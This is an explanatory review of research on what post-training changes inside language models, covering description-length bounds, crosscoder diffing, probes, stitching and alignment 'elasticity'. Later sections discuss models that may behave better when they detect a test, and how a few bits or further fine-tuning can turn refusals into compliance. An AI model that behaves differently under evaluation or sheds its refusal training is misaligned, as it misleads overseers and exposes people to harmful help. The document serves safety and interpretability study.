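Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

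Much of the 4,358 bits is ordinary code. The scripts alone took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, and those for the prompting methods took 3,704. If the 4,358-bit program used a prompting method, its prompt took about 650 bits.

The team also compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at different stages of training. The instruction test uses rules that a program can check, such as writing without commas.

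| | School maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Best score found from random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Best score found after pretraining | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Bits needed for that score after pretraining | About 5 million | About 25 million |
| Bits needed after post-training | About 10,000 or fewer | About 10,000 or fewer |

The first two rows are strong evidence that pretraining supplies most of what these tasks require. The same methods and training examples achieved almost nothing in maths when they started from random weights. The 26.6% for instructions is less impressive than it looks, because gibberish can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the last two rows as showing that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

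### How much the figures can support

All these lengths are upper bounds. A working program of 4,358 bits proves that 4,358 bits are enough for that score, but a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. Likewise, a pretrained model may need fewer than the 5 million bits in the table.

In at least one case the bound looks very loose. The smaller SmolLM3 model reached its best maths score after pretraining with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all 3 billion of its weights at 16 bits each. But storing the training data and script should be enough to reproduce those weights, and the largest training set in the study takes only about 30 million bits. Post-training's apparent effect on program length therefore partly reflects how the researchers stored the change.

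Adapters may also contain less information than their file sizes suggest. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters to memorise random sequences, and the best result on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was about 2 bits memorised per adapter parameter. The true capacity may be higher, but if it is close to 2 bits, counting 16 bits per parameter overstates the information about eightfold.

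Reinforcement learning can find much smaller adapters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, which take 208 bits to store. Each number controls a fixed random mixture of the main directions in the model's weight matrices. Training 13 numbers with supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitating the example answers forces the adapter to absorb their irrelevant details, whereas a reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit. They trained for three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers to each, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total.

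The Qwen model had already been trained as an assistant and may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so the result doesn't show that 208 bits can turn a base model into a good mathematician. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the adapter may mostly change style, for instance by making the model write longer solutions using knowledge it already has.

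A more basic problem with the comparison before and after post-training is that the post-training data for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included training material for GSM8K and the instruction test. A model already trained on a task needs a shorter program to adapt to it, because the weights contain some of the information the program would otherwise supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the drop in program length, and they added two other tasks for that reason. Their pretrained checkpoints also come from before midtraining, which by itself greatly improved Olmo 3's maths. The drop therefore doesn't isolate the effect of post-training or show that post-training merely brought out abilities the model already had.

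The programs also did not recover everything that the later stages added. The best program for pretrained SmolLM3 reached 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained model reached 82.8%. The experiments do not show that a short program can close the remaining 24-point gap.

### Bits stored and bits learned

The length of a program that stores examples includes every detail of those examples, even details that the model never learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that subtracts the unlearned part. Let ℓᵢ be the code length of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and let L be the finished model's average code length on new answers of the same kind. The excess description length after n examples is

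EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Suppose 1,000 answers take 50,000 bits to encode during training, and the finished model needs 40 bits for each new answer. It would encode 1,000 new answers in 40,000 bits, so it has absorbed about 10,000 bits that help it predict answers it hasn't seen. As with epiplexity, completely random answers give a value near zero.

Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. The model's initial score can't separate the two, since it may be zero in both cases. They expect the amount of information the model absorbs to grow differently with more data in each case. They specify that this amount measures improvement in prediction, not changes to representations.

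### A one-bit switch

To see how a single bit can separate refusing from complying, suppose that a base model has learned two policies for dangerous requests, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. One policy, π₀, imitates a cautious professional who declines. The other, π₁, imitates an obliging expert who explains everything. A developer can choose between them with

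P(x) = π_s(x), where s is 0 or 1

Apart from the fixed code that runs the model, this choice takes one bit. Changing s from 0 to 1 reverses the response to every dangerous request. Both policies may have taken an enormous amount of text to learn, but the weights already contain them, so they don't lengthen the program. Choosing one of 1,024 characters would take only ten bits.

An update can also take many bits and change little of a model's behavior. Teaching a model 1,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers takes about 33,000 bits, several times the size of the program that raised Olmo 3 to 72.2%, but it would leave the model's answers to almost all other questions unchanged.

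Real models may not store such neatly separated policies, but the example shows that post-training could make a large difference while adding little information. We can learn a lot from the number of bits about where an assistant's abilities came from, but very little about whether it will behave safely.

A short program for refusal may be a bad sign for a developer who releases a model's weights. If a few bits are enough to make the model refuse dangerous requests, a few may also be enough to make it comply, and the knowledge needed to answer those requests remains in the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure directly to harmful tasks. If access to the weights hardly shortens the program for such a task, releasing them doesn't make the task much easier.

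### What the output layer alone can learn

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a language model can learn by changing only its output layer. This layer multiplies the model's final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of the base model and trained only this layer to match the assistant's token probabilities. They counted what it learned as superficial because the rest of the model still processed the text as before.

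These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Model | Maths problems solved | Harmful responses | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Assistant | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |

The output layer fully reproduced the assistant's safety score. It recovered 58% of the assistant's gain in maths when averaged over two sizes of Llama 2, but only about a quarter for Mistral. In one example, the adjusted model copied the assistant's step-by-step layout for a shopping problem and calculated the three subtotals correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

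The zeros on the safety test are less conclusive than they seem, because the test contained only harmful requests. It didn't measure whether the adjusted model would also refuse harmless requests that look similar. In the maths experiment, the team collected only about 1,000 questions for training, and a larger set might have let the output layer recover more of the gain.

Some of what the layer learned can transfer between models. Chen and colleagues trained a similar correction that takes the base model's highest token scores, so it can work with another model that has the same vocabulary. A correction learned from the 7-billion-parameter models reduced the 13-billion-parameter base model's rate of harmful responses from 80% to zero. In another test, further fine-tuning had raised the smaller assistant's rate from zero to 96%. Attaching the saved correction lowered it to 8%, with almost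 no loss on a general knowledge test.

Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety but less so for reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what one layer can read out. When they trained only the output layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. The length is expected, because an output layer for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,000 numbers has 400 million weights, which take 6.4 billion bits to store at 16 bits each.

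The reply is correct that the output layer is a poor place to look for short programs, but Chen and colleagues' result is still informative. A prompt of only a few hundred bits may alter the representations in almost every layer, which a new output layer leaves unchanged despite taking billions of bits to specify. The maths ability that a new output layer did not recover probably depends on changes in earlier layers, and a short program could still specify those changes.

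## What differs inside a model before and after chat training

The output-layer experiments suggest that post-training also changes a model's earlier layers, but they don't show how. To find out, researchers look for features that only the chat-trained model has, compare a model's internal representations with its answers, and swap parts of one model into another.

### A wrapper around an old ability

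Early experiments on small models suggested that fine-tuning mostly reuses abilities from pretraining. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) used artificial tasks so that the researchers knew what each model had learned. In one task, a small transformer learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. During pretraining it nearly always counted the letter *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could get these right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

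Fine-tuning seems to have left the model's old ability to count a's intact. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's representations. When the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons revived the old ability and made the model worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call a small, local change on top of an intact ability a "wrapper".

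They also tested how quickly a model recovers an ability when retrained on the old task. They fine-tuned small models that write children's stories to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again, and compared them with a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the fine-tuning hadn't eliminated the twists. With one method, 44% or 69% of the stories still had a twist before the retraining began, depending on the learning rate.

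The fine-tuned models kept a trace of the ability to write twists, but it gave them only a modest head start in relearning it. The fairest comparison is with a method that had cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in the model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% or 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the other model. After 3,000 steps the shares were about equal, although the fine-tuned models reached a lower loss than the other model ever did.

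These results also depend on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used rates 10 or 100 times lower than the pretraining average, and at the higher of the two, the old count was sometimes hard to recover with the probe. Olmo 3's learning rate in SFT peaked at about a sixth of its pretraining peak, so real post-training may be less gentle than the fine-tuning in these experiments, though learning rates aren't directly comparable between such different models.

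Three 2024 studies of ordinary language models reached similar conclusions, and Laubrock cites all three as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of what a text has said about each person or object, and concluded that fine-tuning tends to enhance existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones. Lee and colleagues examined how DPO affects toxic language. Kissane and colleagues found that feature dictionaries trained on a base model usually work on its chat version too.

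If a dictionary of features trained only on the base model also works on the chat model, the base model's features have survived chat training. Chat training may also have added new features, but this test can't detect them because the dictionary has no entries for them.

### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, can find new features as well as old ones because its dictionary covers both models. Researchers run the same text through the base model and the chat model and record the two vectors at the same layer and position. An encoder turns this pair of vectors into one list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in which fⱼ is how active entry j is. Each model has its own decoder, which assigns a direction to every entry and rebuilds that model's vector from the active ones:

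base vector ≈ Σ fⱼ bⱼ

chat vector ≈ Σ fⱼ cⱼ

Here bⱼ is the direction for entry j in the base model and cⱼ its direction in the chat model. (Each decoder also adds a fixed offset.) The list of activations is the same for both models, so the entries can differ between them only in their directions. If an entry is of no use in rebuilding the base model's vectors, bⱼ should shrink to zero. The relative norm compares the two lengths:

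½ × [1 + (|cⱼ| − |bⱼ|) / max(|cⱼ|, |bⱼ|)]

The result is 0.5 when an entry's chat direction cⱼ and base direction bⱼ are equally long. If |cⱼ| is 2 and |bⱼ| is 0.1, it is 0.975, so the entry belongs almost entirely to the chat model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count an entry as shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and as chat-only at 0.9 or above, where the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

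Lindsey and colleagues found chat-only entries and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced the concepts behind them. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using a dictionary of 73,728 entries. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 entries that appeared to be chat-only, but most of them were not.

### How the standard loss invents new features

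To keep the list of active entries short, the standard crosscoder adds a penalty of fⱼ(|bⱼ| + |cⱼ|) for each one. This can make a feature look new when the base model merely has it more weakly. Suppose an entry has an activation of 1, the penalty costs 0.4 per unit of length, and the feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. The best length x minimises

(strength − x)² + 0.4x

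The solution is the strength minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative, so the chat direction gets a length of 0.8 and the base direction gets zero. Minder and colleagues call the reduction to zero "complete shrinkage".

The penalty is also the same for one shared entry as for two separate ones that always fire together. A shared entry with an activation of 3 and a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry with the same activations and lengths have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6 and rebuild exactly the same vectors. The dictionary may then split a shared concept in two, which the team calls latent decoupling. They found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only entries that pointed in almost the same direction. Many of these pairs fired mostly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept the same way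 but use it in different contexts.

To detect false entries, the researchers took the direction of each chat-only entry in the chat model, scaled it by the entry's activation, and calculated what multiple of the result best fitted the base model's vectors. They divided that multiple by the best one for the chat model. The ratio is close to 0 if only the chat model has the feature and close to 1 if both models have it equally. They calculated it separately for the part of the vectors that the dictionary had rebuilt and the part it had missed. A high ratio in the rebuilt part points to decoupling, and a high ratio in the missed part points to shrinkage.

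They then trained a second crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active entries (here an average of 100 per token) and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, and using two entries where one would do wastes a place. The table gives the results for this pair of models and four others, counting an entry as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

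| Models compared | New entries, standard loss | Of these, false | New entries, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

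About one entry in 550 is new in the chat version of Gemma. This is good evidence that few features are new, but the figure of 134 depends on the threshold, because a feature can be much stronger in the chat model without being absent from the base model. By the ratio test alone, 301 entries in the BatchTopK dictionary had both ratios below 0.2, and 2,035 had both below 0.6.

The "shared" category is also loose, because the relative norm compares only the lengths of an entry's two directions. An entry counts as shared even if the directions themselves differ. In the BatchTopK dictionary, 61% of the shared entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models, while the other 39% differed by more than about 26 degrees. Some of this difference may be error in the dictionary, but the count of new features doesn't include any real rotation of old ones. Minder and colleagues also note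 that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text.

### What the new features respond to

The chat-only entries in the corrected dictionary are mostly easy to interpret. One responds when a user states something false. Another responds to personal questions, and much more strongly to questions about the model itself. Its activation was 57 when a user asked Gemma about when it had been scared, and 16 when the question was about when people are scared.

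Several entries concern refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and a third after the model has already refused. To test whether the first two affect behaviour, the researchers asked Gemma how to make cheese and added each entry's direction to the model's activations. With the harmful-request direction, Gemma refused and cited safety precautions. With the stereotype direction, it warned against generalising about groups of people. Both times, it then went on to discuss cheese.

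About 40% of the chat-only entries fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. We should perhaps most expect new features here, since these markers have little use outside conversations.

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in behaviour the dictionary captures. They fed the base model's middle-layer vectors into the upper half of the chat model, with and without contributions from the dictionary, and compared the resulting token probabilities with the chat model's own. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Adding the contributions of the whole dictionary reduced the divergence by 59% across whole answers and by 78% near the start of the answer, where the divergence is largest. They also tested the 3,176 entries with the highest relative norms, the same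 number that the standard crosscoder had classed as chat-only. The top half of these reduced the divergence near the start by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%.

Using the chat model's vectors at the template tokens and the base model's vectors everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the entries. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the outputs of a chat model and its base model differ most near the start of an answer, just after the template tokens.

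Over whole answers, however, carrying over only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than carrying over what it did reconstruct. At least as much of the relevant change therefore lies outside the list of features as in it. The list also covers only one layer of each model.

### Features that a crosscoder may miss

The corrected crosscoder makes few false discoveries, but it may overlook real differences. Training favours shared entries because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive entry reduces it for only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) examined this bias with artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every crosscoder in the study learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

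Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves some entries for each model in advance. An entry reserved for one model isn't used to rebuild the other's vectors, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On the artificial data, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually also produced more false ones. They think this is acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

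When applied to the assistant versions of Llama and Qwen, the method found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen. A standard crosscoder found only one broad pro-China feature. Two separately trained model families probably differ far more than a base model and its assistant version, so these results don't show how many features were missed in the count for Gemma.

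A small change after fine-tuning should be even harder to find. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a feature which is weak and rarely active contributes little to the reconstruction error, so it seldom wins one of the limited places among the active entries. It may nonetheless control the behaviour that matters. Their version adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' vectors:

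‖(fine-tuned vector − base vector) − Σ fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

The sum includes only entries outside a reserved shared set, so the shared entries can't absorb the difference. The team also has each model answer the same prompts and runs both sets of answers through both models, which gives the crosscoder more text on which the models differ.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, trained for instance to believe a false fact or to hide a particular word. In every case they found entries that changed the relevant behaviour when added or subtracted, while existing crosscoders found none with a comparable effect. They did not test ordinary chat training. If it also makes small but important changes, a standard crosscoder could miss them, so 134 is not an upper limit on the number of new features in Gemma.

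### What a model represents and what it answers

Even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't show whether its answers use them. Laubrock tested this by comparing probes with answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. The correct answer is known for every text, and the evidence is in the text itself, so the models don't have to recall any facts.

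The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 passages from a local newspaper and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. For each one, Laubrock calculated how much more probability the model assigned to the answer "AI" than to the answer "human". He used d′, a measure of sensitivity, to summarise how well this score separated AI texts from human texts. A d′ of 0 means the score does no better than chance. At a d′ of 1, a randomly chosen AI text has a higher score than a randomly chosen human text in about 76% of comparisons. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to have the higher scores.

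The models' internal activations contained enough information to tell the texts apart. Across the models, the median d′ of the probes was 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper passages and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Simple word counts did at least as well, so the task didn't require a deep understanding of authorship. Even so, the models used this information poorly in their answers, which were often near chance and sometimes clearly below it.

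With identical prompts, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons between a final model and its base model, and the mean fall across the six model families was 0.34. For a base model at chance, a fall of that size would reduce success in the pairwise comparison from 50% to about 40%. In Gemma 3 12B, d′ on the textbook summaries dropped from 1.64 to 0.68. Where Laubrock could measure the training stages separately, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

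The results varied a lot around this average. When two other wordings of the prompt were included, the mean fall was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three wordings. In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. In those conditions, a change in d′ describes a change in the model's graded preferences that a user who sees only the answers might never notice.

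Laubrock can't share the texts because the newspaper articles are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students who wrote the chat messages haven't yet been asked for consent to publication. Outsiders therefore can't check the authorship results, so he added a task with public data.

### The opposite effect on negated statements

The second task was to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The highest d′ Laubrock could measure on this task was 4.54.

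| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the answers of the first four models. Qwen3's answers needed no fixing, and OLMo 3's got slightly worse. The Gemma figures are less reliable because the base models put only 18% to 32% of their probability on the two permitted answers.

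Laubrock trained a separate probe for each version of a model, so the representation could have changed even though probes for truth scored near the maximum both before and after post-training. He also trained probes on statements without a negation and applied them to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, such a probe sorted true and false statements the wrong way round, probably because it tracked whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". After SFT, a probe trained in the same way sorted the negated statements correctly, though far from perfectly in OLMo 2. The geometry at the position where the model answers had therefore changed.

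Post-training also affected how the authorship answers responded to the prompt. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal observer who took this at face value would shift the log odds for "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase is due to these models giving more extreme scores in general, but in most of them the stated percentage also had more influence on the scores, relative to the differences between texts, than it had in the base models.

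### Where the change lies

Laubrock used model stitching to find out which layers were responsible. He took the lower layers from one checkpoint and the upper layers from another, and fed the lower layers' output vectors unchanged into the upper layers. This works because both checkpoints have the same design and come from the same pretrained weights.

Post-training changed more than the last step before the answer. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and −0.04 after it, and the result depended mainly on the first 8 of its 32 layers. A hybrid with those 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59, while the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. For negated statements, the important weights were mostly in layers 9 to 16.

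Both of those hybrids scored outside the range of their two parent models. A third, with one SFT layer at the bottom, scored 0.73, better than either parent. Stitching can therefore create effects of its own. It identifies weights that are enough to change the judgement, but the relevant calculation may happen in later layers that process their output.

Activation patching runs one checkpoint but, at a chosen layer, replaces the vectors at chosen positions with those from the other checkpoint. Because later positions can use information from earlier ones, this helps separate changes in how the model represents a text from changes in how it uses the text afterwards.

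At layer 16, replacing the vectors at the textbook summary had almost no effect. Replacing the vectors at the question and answer cue that followed transferred the whole difference between the models. With the SFT model's vectors there, the Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42. With the base model's vectors, the SFT model rose from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

Training seems to have changed how the model reads out the representation without changing the representation itself, but the lower layers of Apertus complicate this explanation. Up to layer 12 in Apertus, the SFT model's vectors for the summary transferred between 22% and 46% of the difference to the base model. In OLMo 2, they transferred none of it at any layer.

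With negated statements, the results for OLMo 2 and Apertus were reversed. When the OLMo 2 base model received the SFT model's vectors for the statement at layer 12, it gained 82% of the repair. It still gained 75% when the statement came before the question, so the statement's vectors couldn't depend on the question. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation correctly. In Apertus, the statement's vectors carried at most 23% of the repair, and in the two Gemma models they reached 19% and 45%.

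In all these cases, from about the middle of the network onwards, the positions after the text or statement carried the change. By that depth, those positions already contain information from the text, so patching them also transfers whatever earlier layers added there. The patch shows which positions hold the difference at that depth, but not where it arose.

Probes for authorship gave similar results. A probe trained on the base model at the positions of the text worked almost as well on the final model, losing at most 0.15 in d′ on average. At the last position before the answer, the average loss in the upper layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. On this evidence, the claim that post-training leaves representations unchanged is roughly right for the text a model reads but wrong for the positions where it prepares its answer. Negated statements are an exception even within the text, and the patching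 evidence comes from only two models for authorship and four for negation.

### What 2,000 labelled examples can do

Perhaps the same training repairs one judgement and damages another because post-training improves the readout only where the data contain valid examples. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data for set phrases and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements are true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. However, this search can miss examples worded differently, and many other kinds of exercise could teach a model to take account of the word "not".

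He therefore changed the data himself. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of its usual SFT conversations, either alone or with 1,994 added judgements of German news texts. The added judgements had correct labels in one version and random labels in another. In a third, he labelled the more formal texts as AI, in line with a common stereotype. In a fourth, he instead asked an unrelated question about the topic of the same texts. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

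| Added judgements | New texts like the training news | Newspaper passages | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on fewer than 2,000 correct examples greatly improved the model's answers about the authorship of news and textbooks, including texts by AI models that had written none of the training examples. The same training pushed its accuracy on chat messages below chance. The authorship of the chats could still be recovered with probes about as well as before, so the model hadn't lost the information.

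The likely reason is that AI-written news and AI-written chats differ from their human counterparts in different ways. Laubrock trained a probe on news in the base model and applied it to the chats, and it also got the order wrong. He then compared its scores with the fine-tuned model's answers, text by text. The correlation was 0.68 after training on correct labels and 0.04 after training on random labels. Classifiers based on word and letter sequences in the news predicted the answers less well and added little beyond the probe's score.

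This is strong evidence that the model reuses pretrained features, because the probe that predicts the new answers comes from a model that had not been trained on the labels. The small dataset trained the model to use a signal it already represented, even on texts where that signal is misleading. A developer who corrects a model's judgement with a few thousand examples could easily miss this failure by testing only on texts similar to those examples.

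The experiment doesn't explain the decline after ordinary post-training. Training on the 20,000 conversations without added judgements left the authorship answers close to the base model's, whereas the official SFT had lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper and textbook texts. Laubrock used about 2% of the official conversations and trained small adapters instead of all the weights, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

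### Evaluation awareness from stage to stage

The same gap between what a model represents and what it answers appears when the question is whether the model is being tested. This matters more directly for safety, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test would make safety evaluations misleading. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this awareness in six models and followed it through the stages of Olmo 3's training, at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

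Researchers used 16 pairs of prompts to compute a direction meant to distinguish ordinary users from evaluators. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one suggests an ordinary user and the other an evaluator. The researchers subtracted the model's last-token vector for the evaluator prompt from its vector for the user prompt and averaged the differences. They then tested whether this direction separated real user messages from benchmark questions. At the best layer in each of the six models, a randomly chosen user message scored higher than a randomly chosen benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

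The base versions of Olmo 3 already separated the two kinds of prompt. Separation improved after SFT and then stayed roughly level. The direction separating them also changed between the base model and SFT, then changed very little. Its cosine similarity between the base model and the later stages was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one (angles of about 44 and 34 degrees). Among the SFT, DPO and final Think models, the similarity was at least 0.998 (an angle of less than 4 degrees).

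SFT therefore rotated an existing direction noticeably, and the later stages barely changed it. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so even directions 44 degrees apart are strongly similar. Some of the rotation may come from the prompt format, because the probe reads the last token of the chat template, and Minder and colleagues' results suggest that chat training changes the model a great deal at template positions.

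The models rarely mentioned that they might be taking a test. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, another language model detected at least a weak sign of awareness of being tested in 0.9% of the 32-billion-parameter base model's answers, 3.4% after SFT and 6.1% in the final Think model. Nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The Think model also writes out its reasoning, which gives it more chances to mention a test.

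The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain such a remark. Across individual prompts, its correlation with the remarks stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than a random direction could produce. A low rate of such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side did make such remarks more common. Heidari and colleagues write in their abstract that this effect grows with every training stage, which fits the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect was strongest in the base version, weakened after SFT and partly returned in the Think version, even though the direction barely moved between the last three stages. A direction's influence on what a model writes can therefore change while the direction stays nearly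 fixed, and comparing directions alone would not reveal that change.

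## Whether aligned models spring back to their pretrained behaviour

Companies often train an assistant further, for example on their own documents. Even harmless training of this kind can make it comply with more dangerous requests. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains this fragility through compression. It uses the term "elasticity" to compare a language model to a spring that alignment training stretches and further training releases. The paper won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

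They formally define a model as elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back close to its original behaviour with far less data than the alignment training used. They also derive a theorem about why this should happen.

### Datasets as trees

The theory treats every answer in a dataset as a string of 0s and 1s. Together the answers form a token tree, which branches one way for 0 and the other for 1. Each answer is a path from the root to an end point, whose weight is the share of answers that finish there.

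A network of limited size can't learn the whole tree, so the theory includes only the top d layers, where d grows with the number of parameters. The model then compresses these layers with Huffman coding, which gives more common answers shorter codes.

Training on several datasets becomes joint compression of all of them. The weights in the combined tree are the average of the weights in the separate trees, in proportion to the size of each dataset. With pretraining data D₁ and alignment data D₂, this gives

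p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

Every answer gets a code based on the combined weights, so a small dataset that differs from the rest is expensive to encode.

A third, much smaller dataset D₃ represents later fine-tuning. According to the theorem, as D₃ grows from zero, the compression rate on the alignment data changes faster than the rate on the pretraining data by a factor of order k, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|. For the small Olmo 3 model, k is about 130 if SFT counts as the alignment data. If a disturbance changes the code length of the pretraining data by 0.001 bits per token, the theorem predicts a change of roughly 0.13 bits per token for the SFT data. Multiplied by dataset size, each change comes to about 5.9 billion bits.

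This equality is the basis of the spring analogy. Two springs joined end to end carry the same force, so stiffness times extension is the same for both, and the softer spring stretches more. In the analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness, and the change in the model's KL divergence from that dataset is the extension.

### One dataset gains what the other loses

A tree with only two answers, "comply" and "refuse", is enough to check the theorem. Suppose the pretraining data contain 100,000 responses to dangerous requests, of which 90% comply, and the alignment data contain 1,000, of which 90% refuse. Then k is 100, and the jointly trained model refuses 10.8% of the time. The table shows how the code lengths change when 100 more responses are added to the mixture.

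| The 100 new responses | Pretraining data, bits per response | Alignment data, bits per response |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | −0.000013 | +0.0013 |
| All refuse | +0.00011 | −0.0104 |

The alignment data change about 100 times as much as the pretraining data, but in the opposite direction, whereas under the theorem both would change in the same direction.

The paper is also inconsistent about what that direction means. Ji and colleagues define a normalised compression rate as

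log M − (compression rate)

where M is the number of end points in the pruned tree. A lower compression rate means shorter codes, so by this equation a *higher* normalised rate is better. The text after the equation says that a smaller one is better. The theorem says that both normalised rates rise, so a disturbance would improve the compression of both datasets by the equation, and worsen it for both by the text.

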